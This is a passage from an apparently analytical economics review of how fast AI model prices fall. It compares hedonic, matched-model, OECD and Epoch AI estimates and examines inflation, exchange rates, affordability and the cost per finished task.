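The finding that prices were flat in the first half of 2026 also applies only to list prices. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that tokens were getting cheaper. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, citing indexes based on data from Silicon Data and from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Some of that fall may have come after July, and some may reflect discounts or customers moving to cheaper models. Zhu has no data on what customers actually pay. If discounts grew over the period, actual prices fell faster than the index.

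### The audit of the capability scale

A hedonic index is only as accurate as its measure of quality, and training models on test questions, known as contamination, can inflate their benchmark scores. Contamination is visible in the data because later models score higher on the benchmark than their results on other tests would predict.

Zhu planned to test each anchor by comparing models released before and after the benchmark's publication. This was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly every model in the data, so Zhu instead compared models by year of release. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed this second test: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (tests of common sense), and ARC AI2 (school science questions). Many of the estimates based on the cheapest qualifying model also use MMLU and GPQA Diamond,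 so those two failures matter beyond this index. The failures are consistent with contamination but don't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The two scales ranked models in almost exactly the same order (rank correlation 0.998), but the index fell more slowly on the new one. The table gives the annual log rate of decline with each set of anchors, for three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates. A negative number in an interval means that the price rose.

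| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main index) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The plausible-values method draws 20 possible capabilities for each model, calculates the index with each set and combines the results. Because the draws ignore prices, it tends to make the price gradient too flat and underestimate how fast prices fall. The point-estimate method treats the best guess of each model's capability as exact. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. Zhu does not know which method is correct for these data, so he reports a range of 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year, a fall of 29% to 59%.

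Two scales that rank the models alike can give such different rates because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. In the invented market, suppose that a revised scale puts C at 1.2 instead of 2. The order A, B, C is the same, but average capability in March is 0.73 instead of 1, and the index ends at 60 instead of 50.

In the real data, the average gain in capability was about the same on both scales, and the difference came from the price gradient. With the point-estimate method, β in the first window was 1.24 with all ten anchors and only 0.27 without the six. One standard deviation of capability was therefore worth a 3.5-fold price difference on the first scale and a 1.3-fold difference on the second. The large steps, and most of the fall, came in 2025, when the two gradients were furthest apart, so the choice of anchors had its greatest effect then.

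Other checks on the scale offer some reassurance, but they are weak. The scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index across 504 models, and its rankings also agree reasonably well with human preferences on the LMArena leaderboard. However, the 0.998 correlation shows that two scales can rank models almost identically and still give different rates.

In all six cells of the table, the central estimates have hedonic prices falling faster than matched-model prices, by a factor of 5 to 12. This is good evidence that matched-model indices understate the decline. The size of the decline is much less certain, and without the six anchors, two of the three intervals include the possibility that prices did not fall.

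### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own quality-adjusted index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that it fell by 80% on average between March 2023 and January 2025. By Zhu's calculation, the log rate was about 0.88 a year, at the top of the range in the table above. However, the index covers earlier months and includes image and audio models as well as text.

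The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that the price index for text models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a log rate of about 0.7 a year, or roughly a halving each year, which is a little faster than Zhu's main estimate but well inside its interval.

The agreement is encouraging, though the two indices are less independent than they look. According to *AIKoD data*, the OECD's note on the database behind the index, staff collect catalogue prices from cloud companies' websites, so these are also list prices. When several companies sell a model, its price is the average of their prices, not the lowest. The quality score combines four sources, including MMLU and GPQA, both of which failed the test for contamination.

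The OECD makes one adjustment that Zhu's per-token index lacks. It calculates the price of a text model as

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The coefficient is meant to account for reasoning tokens. A model that charges $2 for input and $10 for output per million tokens, and generates 5,000 tokens to give a 1,000-token answer, has an ordinary blended price of $4 per million tokens. A coefficient of 5 raises this to $14. But the note defines the coefficient as the inverse, visible tokens divided by total tokens, which would give 0.2 and lower the price to $2, making the reasoning model look cheaper than an ordinary one. This is probably a mistake in the description, but if the calculation follows it, the index overstates the fall in price since reasoning models became common.

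### From 1.7-fold to 13-fold

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given score falls 13-fold per year. This is a log rate of 2.56, five times Zhu's 0.51. The table shows both estimates on the same scale, along with the ones between them.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Log rate per year | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | List price of a model already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07-fold |
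| Zhu, hedonic | Average list price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |
| OECD, text models | List price per token, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 0.7 | 2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of running GPQA Diamond at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.34 | 3.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best deals | The same, leaving out models that an earlier one beat on both price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.67 | 5.3-fold |
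| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score, on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 2.56 | 13-fold |

No one has exactly broken down the gap of about 2.05 between 0.51 and 2.56, but the available evidence gives a rough idea of what contributes most to it.

Part of the gap comes from following the cheapest offer instead of the average one. When Gundlach and colleagues restricted their regression to the best deals, the log rate rose by 0.33 on GPQA Diamond and 0.51 on the mock AIME papers. Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability. Its price per token fell by 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median, slightly less than the hedonic index, and by 0.84 for the top quarter. Following the cheapest model therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the gap at most.

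Measuring price per question instead of per token probably explains more of the disagreement. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 8,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one charges $5 and needs 1,000. The price per token has halved, but the cost of the answer has dropped 16-fold, from 8 cents to half a cent. The effort setting has a similar effect, since a strong new model at low effort may match an older one at high effort. Zhu gives each model the same price at every setting, so the per-token index leaves out this saving. Roodman and Bye count it in full because they look for the cheapest way to reach each score.

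The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues' regression on all models is close to a hedonic index but uses the cost of the whole benchmark, and it gives 1.34 where Zhu has 0.51. Their regression also covers a different period and relies on one benchmark, so tokens may not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tries to estimate a price per completed task, but that estimate can't settle the question because it includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

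The two methods also value an improvement differently. A hedonic index uses what the market charges for better models at the time, while Epoch AI's method compares the current price of a given score with what that score used to cost. The capability of the average model on sale rose by about one standard deviation a year. For that gain to make a hedonic index fall 13-fold, a model one standard deviation better would have to cost about 15 times as much. In Zhu's data it costs between 1.7 and 2.7 times as much, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty.

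The gradient should be small in a market where new models cost about as much as the models they surpass and older models stay on the list. In the invented market, where all prices were equal, the gradient was zero even though buyers got much better models for their money. So a hedonic index can understate the gains to buyers who switch quickly. It also can't measure the whole benefit to users, which depends on what better answers are worth to them.

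The age of the capabilities also explains some of the difference, because Roodman and Bye's average includes newly reached scores, whose cost falls fastest. But even their 4.7-fold rate of decline for two-year-old scores is a log rate of 1.55, three times the main hedonic estimate.

The difference in periods probably doesn't help explain the disagreement. Epoch AI's data start in 2023, before the main run of Zhu's index, but extending that index back to 2024 gives a slower fall in prices. The estimates for the longer periods are between 0.23 and 0.31, with intervals that include zero. The choice of benchmarks may explain more. Epoch AI's five include mathematics, where costs fell faster than average, while the capability scale draws on 64 benchmarks of many kinds.

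What customers buy could matter more than any of these. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, however many customers use it. Zhu also had 2025 usage figures for 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. A hedonic index for these models fell 7-fold over the year (1.94 in logs), or 21-fold (3.07 in logs) when each model was weighted by its share of tokens. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually quick to switch, and one marketplace over one year is limited evidence. But the two hedonic estimates fall on either side of Epoch AI's 13-fold, so the choice of models and weights can matter as much as the choice of method.

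How much prices fall for a particular buyer depends on the buyer's habits. A firm whose software calls the same model all year can expect its price to fall by about 7%. A developer who tests new models every few months, picks the cheapest one that does the job and adjusts its effort setting can hope for a fall closer to 13-fold, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Zhu's 40% describes the list as a whole, so it is a reasonable figure for a buyer who switches models as the market does but doesn't search for the cheapest option.

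The choice of index also affects estimates of how much AI an economy uses, because statisticians calculate quantity by dividing spending by a price index. If businesses doubled their spending on tokens in a year, the quality-adjusted quantity would be 2.1 times the previous year's under the matched-model index and 3.3 times under the hedonic index.

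## Inflation, exchange rates and incomes

All the prices so far are nominal, which means they are in the dollars of their own day. A dollar buys less in 2026 than it did in 2020, so a nominal price understates how much cheaper something has become. Economists correct for this by calculating a real price:

real price = nominal price × (price index in the base month ÷ price index now)

The usual index for households is the consumer price index (CPI), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates each month from the cost of a typical basket of purchases. If the CPI rises from 100 to 103 in a year, inflation is 3%, and the real price of something that cost $10 all year falls to $9.71 in start-of-year dollars.

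With log rates, correcting for 3% inflation means adding about 0.03, the natural logarithm of 1.03. The table applies this correction to Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed benchmark score, Zhu's two indices and a price that never changes.

| Measure | Nominal log rate | Real log rate | Nominal yearly fall | Real yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given score | 2.56 | 2.59 | 13-fold | 13.4-fold |
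| Hedonic index | 0.51 | 0.54 | 40% | 42% |
| Matched-model index | 0.07 | 0.10 | 7% | 9% |
| Constant price | 0 | 0.03 | 0% | 3% |

Correcting for inflation makes no practical difference to the first two rows. The 95% interval for the hedonic index, 0.11 to 0.89, is 26 times as wide as the correction. But the correction makes the matched-model decline more than 40% faster and accounts for all of the last row.

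The list price of the strongest models fell 7.5-fold in nominal terms, from $60 for GPT-3 to $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since June 2020, so GPT-3 cost about $78 in today's money, and the real fall is nearly tenfold.

### A subscription that stays at $20

OpenAI has charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, its standard subscription for individuals, since February 2023. The CPI rose 8% between that month and September 2025, from 300.8 to 324.8, which reduced the fee to $18.52 in February 2023 dollars. If inflation has run at 3% since September 2025, the fee is now about $17.85 in February 2023 dollars, 11% below where it started.

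Inflation alone has lowered the real price of the $20 subscription, and only by a small amount in almost four years. The token price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell about 300-fold in less than half that time. The same $20 now pays for far better models than it did in early 2023, which helps people who were already willing to pay it but does very little for those who could not afford it.

### Comparisons across decades

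Inflation of 3% a year makes little difference over 18 months, but it doubles prices in about 23 years and raises them 19-fold in a century. Price comparisons between technologies over long periods therefore depend on whether the prices are nominal or real.

Roodman and Bye estimate that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples only make sense as ratios of log rates, because dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 54 would give a factor below 1, which would mean electricity's price was rising. Dividing AI's log rate of 2.56 by each multiple gives the older technology's log rate.

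Their summary does not state which of the older series they corrected for inflation. The last column of the table shows how much this could matter by assuming that a series was nominal and applying 3% inflation to both that series and AI.

| Technology | Published multiple | Implied log rate | Implied yearly fall | Multiple if the series was nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 3.9 |
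| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 5.7 |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 15 |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 5% | 34 |

A correction of 0.03 barely changes the result for DNA sequencing and computing, but it matters a lot for electricity, where it is more than half of the rate.

The electricity prices were probably adjusted for inflation. Thomas Edison's first customers in New York paid roughly 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1882, and the average American price in 1973 was about 2 cents, a 12-fold nominal fall, or 2.7% a year. General prices rose a little over fourfold between those dates, so the real price fell about 50-fold, or 4.2% a year. The implied rate of nearly 5% is much closer to the real rate than to the nominal one. If so, the comparison sets a nominal AI price against a real electricity price, but adjusting the AI price for inflation as well would raise the multiple only from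 54 to about 55.

The choice of deflator matters even less. In Our World in Data's (2026) dataset on the costs of 66 technologies, the DNA sequencing figures are adjusted for inflation with the US GDP deflator. That index covers everything the country produces, while the CPI covers only what households buy. The two inflation rates usually differ by a fraction of a percentage point a year, which is negligible for a price that nearly halves every year.

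The choice of period affects the comparison much more than inflation does. Comparing AI's first five commercial years with the whole history of another technology favours AI, particularly since Epoch AI finds that the price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in autumn 2007 to under $8,000 in autumn 2011, as laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. That is about 5.5-fold a year, a log rate of 1.7. AI's 13-fold annual fall is still faster than the fall in sequencing costs over those four years, its best period, but in log terms it is only one and a half times as fast, not four times.

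### The price in hours of work

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the deflator altogether. In a 1996 study of lighting, he asked how long a person had to work to buy a fixed amount of light:

price in hours of work = nominal price ÷ hourly wage

His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, which an old 100-watt bulb gives off in about forty minutes. In 1800 that much light from tallow candles cost 40 cents, which took a worker 5.4 hours to earn. In 1992 the same light from a compact fluorescent bulb cost about an eighth of a cent, or less than half a second of work. The nominal price fell about 325-fold, the real price about 3,500-fold and the price in hours about 45,000-fold. The fall in hours is much larger because wages rose far more than prices did.

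Nordhaus argued that statisticians compiling price indices had followed the prices of candles, then gas, then electricity, but had mostly missed the gains from moving between them. He estimated that this overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of around a thousand over two centuries. The same thing happens when a matched-model index follows GPT-4's price and leaves out the cheaper model that replaced it.

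Prices are also easier to picture in hours of work than in deflated dollars. A worker on $36 an hour, close to the American private-sector average, earns one cent a second. Answering a GPQA Diamond question cost 30 cents in January 2025, or 30 seconds of that worker's time, and 18 months later it cost the equivalent of 0.04 seconds. For someone earning 50 cents an hour, the time fell from 36 minutes to about three seconds. That is still 72 times as long as the first worker needs, but three seconds of work is unlikely to stop anyone from asking a question.

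The working time needed to pay for the $20 subscription has hardly changed. At average American earnings, it was about 36 minutes in February 2023 and 33 minutes in September 2025. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, it is two and three-quarter hours, the same as in 2023, because Congress has not raised the minimum. At 50 cents an hour, it is 40 hours.

The method's result depends on whose wage goes into it, and an average wage describes few people well. That dependence is a weakness, but it is useful for asking who can afford something.

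### AI in official inflation figures

The CPI covers what households buy, including AI products, so if it badly mismeasures their prices, it is also wrong as a deflator for AI prices. This hardly affects the deflator, because the category "Computer Software and Accessories" makes up only 0.035% of the core CPI (the index without food and energy). The mismeasurement has a much larger effect on the official measure of what AI costs consumers.

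*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines this category for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It focuses mainly on a second inflation measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses for its inflation target. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles this index and takes its software price data from the CPI. Software makes up 1.2% of core PCE, over thirty times its share of the core CPI. The BEA bases its weights on what businesses report selling, while the BLS uses what households report spending. Households in the 2024 survey reported spending an average of $27.52 a year on software. A year of ChatGPT Plus costs almost nine times that.

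This price series fell by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, but from November 2025 to March 2026 it rose at an annualised rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months. Core PCE inflation ran at 4.4% over those months, with software contributing two-thirds of a percentage point. Hoenig (2026) reports in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* that the CPI for software and accessories was up a record 17% on the year in June 2026.

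Official figures showed software prices rising at a record pace while the price of a given AI capability was falling many-fold. This is partly because the two series cover different things, but the method also matters. The BLS prices software by matched models and makes no explicit adjustment for quality. According to Barbarino and colleagues, this used to work fairly well. When a new version of a program came out, sellers discounted the old one, and in a competitive market the discount roughly matched the value of the new features. The index recorded the discount and so captured the improvement indirectly.

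This mechanism fails for subscriptions because a program that updates itself every few weeks leaves no old version to discount. When a company replaces one-off licences with subscriptions, the product that the BLS was tracking disappears. Many companies also include AI features for a fixed monthly fee and pay for the computing themselves. As customers use the features more, the companies raise the fee to cover the cost, and the index records a pure price rise even though customers are getting more.

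Several well-known products have followed roughly this path. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft raised the monthly price of its personal Microsoft 365 plan by 30% in January 2025, the plan's first increase. Adobe then raised the price of one of its photography plans by 50%, and Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks, its accounting software, by 45%. The investment bank Goldman Sachs noted that inflation statistics count these increases without adjusting for the added AI features. That is a fair criticism of the statistics, but customers who did not want the features still faced higher prices, even as tokens became cheaper.

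#### Adjusting software for quality

Barbarino and colleagues estimate how a quality adjustment might change the measured rise in software prices. In 117 comparisons of successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a range of benchmarks, they found an average improvement of 39.4% between November 2025 and March 2026. They assumed that only a quarter of this gain reached consumer software, since better models do not improve a spreadsheet by the same amount. That is about 9.9% in four months, which compounds to 32.6% a year. Software prices had risen 74.3% on the same annualised basis, so the adjusted rise is 1.743 ÷ 1.326 − 1, or 31%.

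They also corrected for flash drives and blank discs, which are in the CPI category but not in the PCE one. Flash drive prices had risen about 70% since November, as data centres bought up memory chips. Assuming such items make up 30% of the CPI category, they subtracted 30% of the flash drive increase, which lowered the total from 73% to 52%.

This subtraction looks like a mistake. If the PCE category contains no flash drives, software should make up all of it, and software prices had risen by 74%. The subtraction instead keeps flash drives in the category at a weight of 30% and treats their price as unchanged. Removing them correctly changes almost nothing, because flash drive and software prices rose at nearly the same rate.

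| Annualised rise, November 2025 to March 2026 | As Barbarino and colleagues calculate it | With software as the whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Flash drives and discs removed | 52% | 74% |
| Also a quarter of the AI gain | 22% | 31% |
| Also half of the AI gain | 1% | 2% |

With the corrected figures, the quarter assumption cuts software's contribution to core PCE inflation from 0.66 percentage points to about 0.33, rather than to the 0.24 given in the note. Mismeasurement could still explain a large part of the surge, but that conclusion now depends entirely on the quality adjustment, which is the least certain step.

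The 39.4% average depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage improvement when the starting score is low. A model that goes from 20% to 30% on a benchmark has improved by 50%, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has improved by only 12.5%, although it has halved its errors. The right pass-through is also unknown. Barbarino and colleagues present their figures as scenarios, and the evidence doesn't support treating them as more than that.

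In Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that if a model becomes twice as useful while its recorded cost stays the same, the national accounts understate real output. They propose that the BLS and BEA develop experimental measures that adjust software price indices using benchmark scores or reliability data. User satisfaction ratings and usage records could also be evidence of quality.

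Such adjustments have precedent. Zhu recounts that earlier researchers found that a matched-model index for microprocessors understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped discounting older chips, while hedonic methods based on performance scores captured the decline. The BLS has also tried hedonic models for cloud computing, though only as an exploration. Quality is harder to measure for language models than for chips, whose speed is fairly easy to test. Zhu's hedonic rate depended heavily on which benchmarks went into the scale. Zhu concludes that benchmark-based adjustment is feasible now if the agency publishes the choices behind it and shows how much the index moves when they change.

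Makridis and Brynjolfsson also want a timely index of how much AI the economy uses, built from the token counts that sellers already keep. They suggest converting the counts into a standard unit so that different models can be compared. The conversion would have to account for differences in how models split text into tokens and in how many tokens they need for a task.

Estimates of AI's real size will vary widely until there is an agreed method. If spending doubles, using Epoch AI's 13-fold price fall as the deflator gives a 26-fold rise in quantity, while a matched-model index gives about a twofold rise. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes an estimate of the first kind, in which quality-adjusted AI grows more than twentyfold a year. In June, BEA (2026) promised to publish experimental statistics within the year on the size of the American AI economy, covering activities such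 as building data centres and developing algorithms.

### The same $20 in four countries

A price that is modest in one country can be unaffordable in another. The table compares a $20 monthly subscription with gross national income per head, which is a country's total income divided by its population. The incomes are rounded World Bank figures for 2023.

| Country | Yearly income per head, market rates | Subscription as share of income | Yearly income per head, PPP | Subscription as share of PPP income |
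|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $80,000 | 0.3% | $80,000 | 0.3% |
| Brazil | $9,000 | 2.7% | $20,000 | 1.2% |
| India | $2,500 | 9.6% | $10,000 | 2.4% |
| Uganda | $1,000 | 24% | $3,000 | 8% |

Market exchange rates are the ones banks use. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates adjust for differences in price levels between countries. Rent, haircuts and vegetables cost less in Uganda than in the United States, so an income of $1,000 at market exchange rates buys about as much in Uganda as $3,000 buys in the United States.

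The market-rate column is the right one for a subscription with a price fixed in dollars, because a Ugandan customer has to buy $20 with shillings at the market exchange rate, however low local rents are. The PPP column shows what the burden would be if the seller lowered its price in line with local prices, to about $7 a month in Uganda and $5 in India. Some sellers partly do this with regional plans. PPP also indicates what a subscriber gives up, since the $20 that an Indian subscriber sends abroad would buy goods at home that cost about $80 in the United States.

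One measure of affordability is the UN Broadband Commission's target that entry-level broadband in developing countries should cost less than 2% of monthly income per head by 2025. A $20 monthly subscription falls below that limit only where income per head is above $12,000 a year. It is slightly over the limit in Brazil and twelve times the limit in Uganda. The target was for the internet connection alone, and a household would have to pay for both to use a chat application by subscription.

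These figures understate the share of income that most people would spend on a subscription. High earners raise income per head above what most people receive, and part of national income goes to companies and governments instead of households. Even in the United States, a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage would spend 1.6% of gross pay on the subscription, five times the share in the table.

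Economic growth will close the gap only slowly. For a $20 subscription to fall from 24% of Ugandan income to 2%, dollar income per head would have to grow 12-fold, which takes about 50 years at 5% a year. A 13-fold price cut, the yearly average in Epoch AI's data, would have the same effect in one year if sellers passed it on to subscribers.

Exchange rates can also undo a price cut. For a buyer outside the United States,

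real local price = dollar price × exchange rate ÷ local price index

where the exchange rate is the number of local units per dollar. Nigeria's currency, the naira, traded officially at about 460 to the dollar in February 2023 and about 1,500 in September 2025. A subscription billed at $20 went from 9,200 naira a month to 30,000. Even if Nigerian consumer prices doubled in that time, the real price rose by about 60%, while for an American it fell by 7%. Someone paying by the token was better protected, since a price that falls 13-fold a year outruns any ordinary devaluation. Someone whose software kept calling the same model, at a list price that falls 7% a year, was not.

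## The cost of a finished task and of the best model

The price of a token is only one of the things that determine what a customer pays:

bill = tasks × calls per task × tokens per call × price per token

A call is one request from the customer's software to the model. If the token price falls but the other three factors together grow by more, the bill goes up.

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer 10,000 customer questions a year, making one 1,000-token call per question at $10 per million tokens. A year later, the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the firm has switched to a reasoning model that uses three times as many tokens per call. Its software now makes five calls per question, to look up the customer's account and check the draft, and it handles twice as many questions. Token use has therefore risen 30-fold (3 × 5 × 2).

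| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10-fold fall |
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15-fold rise |
| Cost per question | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | 50% rise |
| Questions | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2-fold rise |
| Yearly bill | $100 | $300 | 3-fold rise |

At second-year prices, the first-year service would cost $10. The firm pays $300 for the new service because it wants better answers and more of them, so the larger bill doesn't mean it is worse off. However, a firm with $100 to spend could buy the old service ten times over but only a third of the new one.

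Extra calls are particularly expensive for agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in steps, such as searching, reading the results and running code. Each step is a new call, and the software usually resends the whole record of the task. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step task sends 2,000 tokens in the first call, 100,000 in the last and 2.55 million in all. That costs $20.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard input price, or about $2 if the software stores each new piece and rereads it at the cached price. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total input, so long tasks get expensive quickly, even with caching.

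The cost of a task can also rise when the list price does not. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and its cost per task would have reached $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of cached input.

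### The bill for a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the total cost of running the same benchmark in full on successive models, whatever their scores. The cost rose for GPQA Diamond. For SWE-bench Verified it stayed roughly constant on average, but reached thousands of dollars for some models. They attribute this to demand for better models, which are larger and reason for longer. The extra cost equalled or exceeded the savings from the fall in the price of a given score.

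These totals probably understate the growth in bills for customers who always use the newest models, because those customers may also give the models more work. They are a poor guide to the average customer, because they count every model equally, however few people use it. On the OpenRouter marketplace, at least, most tokens go to models far from the frontier. Tunguz, an investor, calculates that six models handled 80% of the volume there in one week of August 2026. Their blended price was $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Fable 5, and they delivered about 77% of the best model's performance.

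Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Whether the price rose or fell depends on which of the three versions of the calculation is used.

| Series | Months covered | Annual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 4.3-fold rise |
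| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | 2.2-fold rise | 15% fall to 5.8-fold rise |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

Every interval includes no change, and the data are compatible with finished work having become much cheaper or much more expensive. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count, so the series can't show whether a model's own token use changed over time. The last series also annualizes four months of price changes. An earlier version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, which Zhu has since withdrawn.

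### Price trends by class of model

The bill also depends on which class of model a customer uses. For each class, Du estimates a price half-life, the time it takes the price to halve.

| Class | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Yearly fall | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

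The trend line accounts for 3% of the variation in flagship prices (R² = 0.03), so knowing the date barely helps a buyer predict what the best models will cost.

The half-lives are rough even for the other two classes. Du's fitted line for mid-priced models starts at $60.73, twelve times the upper limit of the class. Du also lists GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship but starts the typical mid-class price path with it. If the mid class includes models that were once flagships, part of its fall in price is the difference between an old flagship and a newer, cheaper model.

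Du attributes the flagships' erratic prices to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In the third quarter of that year, reasoning models cost 83 times as much per token as other models. By early 2025 they cost about half as much, because DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below the price of OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium reflected market power rather than higher costs. This is convincing for the price of a token, but reasoning models use more tokens per answer, and customers pay for those extra tokens even when there is no premium.

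### The best model and its cheaper successors

The cost of a finished task shows more clearly how quickly cheaper models catch up with the best one. The table shows four OpenAI models at their highest effort setting on the Intelligence Index, with costs from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

| Model | List price, input and output | Cost per task | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra |
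|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 and $20 | $1.99 | 6 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $3.26 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $1.05 | 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.72 | 1 point lower |

OpenAI released the last three within a month. GPT-6 Astra's performance cost $3.26 per task in early September, and by the end of the month almost the same performance cost 72 cents. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Most of the saving comes from Sol's token price, which is a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra's was.

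Earlier in the year, cheaper models also scored close to Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a full run of the index cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8, the previous leader, which scored about 5% lower. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) shows that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 at about a third of the cost.

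By then, however, customers who insisted on the best model were already waiting for the next one. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 scores higher still. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task and generated 275 million tokens over the whole index, almost four times the median for competing models (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

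The $26.54 is not comparable with the September figures because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests, and costs can be compared only within the same version of the index. It revised the index on 4 September, three days after reporting that Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task. On the revised index, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Since GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task, Fable 5.1 must have cost about $8, more than double its earlier figure at the same list price.

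The last few points on the index cost the most to gain. On its older version, Fable 5.1's five effort settings scored from 58 to 66 and used between 13.1 million and 143.7 million output tokens. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and the highest scored 66 for another $1.04. On a chart Willison describes, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task, and the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3, or 14 to 107 times as much.

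### Ord's argument that the cost of reasoning lasts

These examples leave open whether future gains in capability will keep requiring more tokens, but the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that they mostly would. A company can improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it generate more reasoning tokens for each answer. The company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users. If training costs $100 million, it adds 10 cents to each of a billion answers, or 1 cent to each of 10 billion. The cost of reasoning tokens per answer doesn't fall as the company sells more answers.

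Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making long reasoning productive. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored only slightly higher than its predecessor when it used the same number of tokens. Most of its improvement came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many.

Ord then compares the gains from more computing per answer with the gains from more reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On AIME problems, 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing, but about half as steeply for reinforcement learning. Moving from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about 10,000 times as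 much of it.

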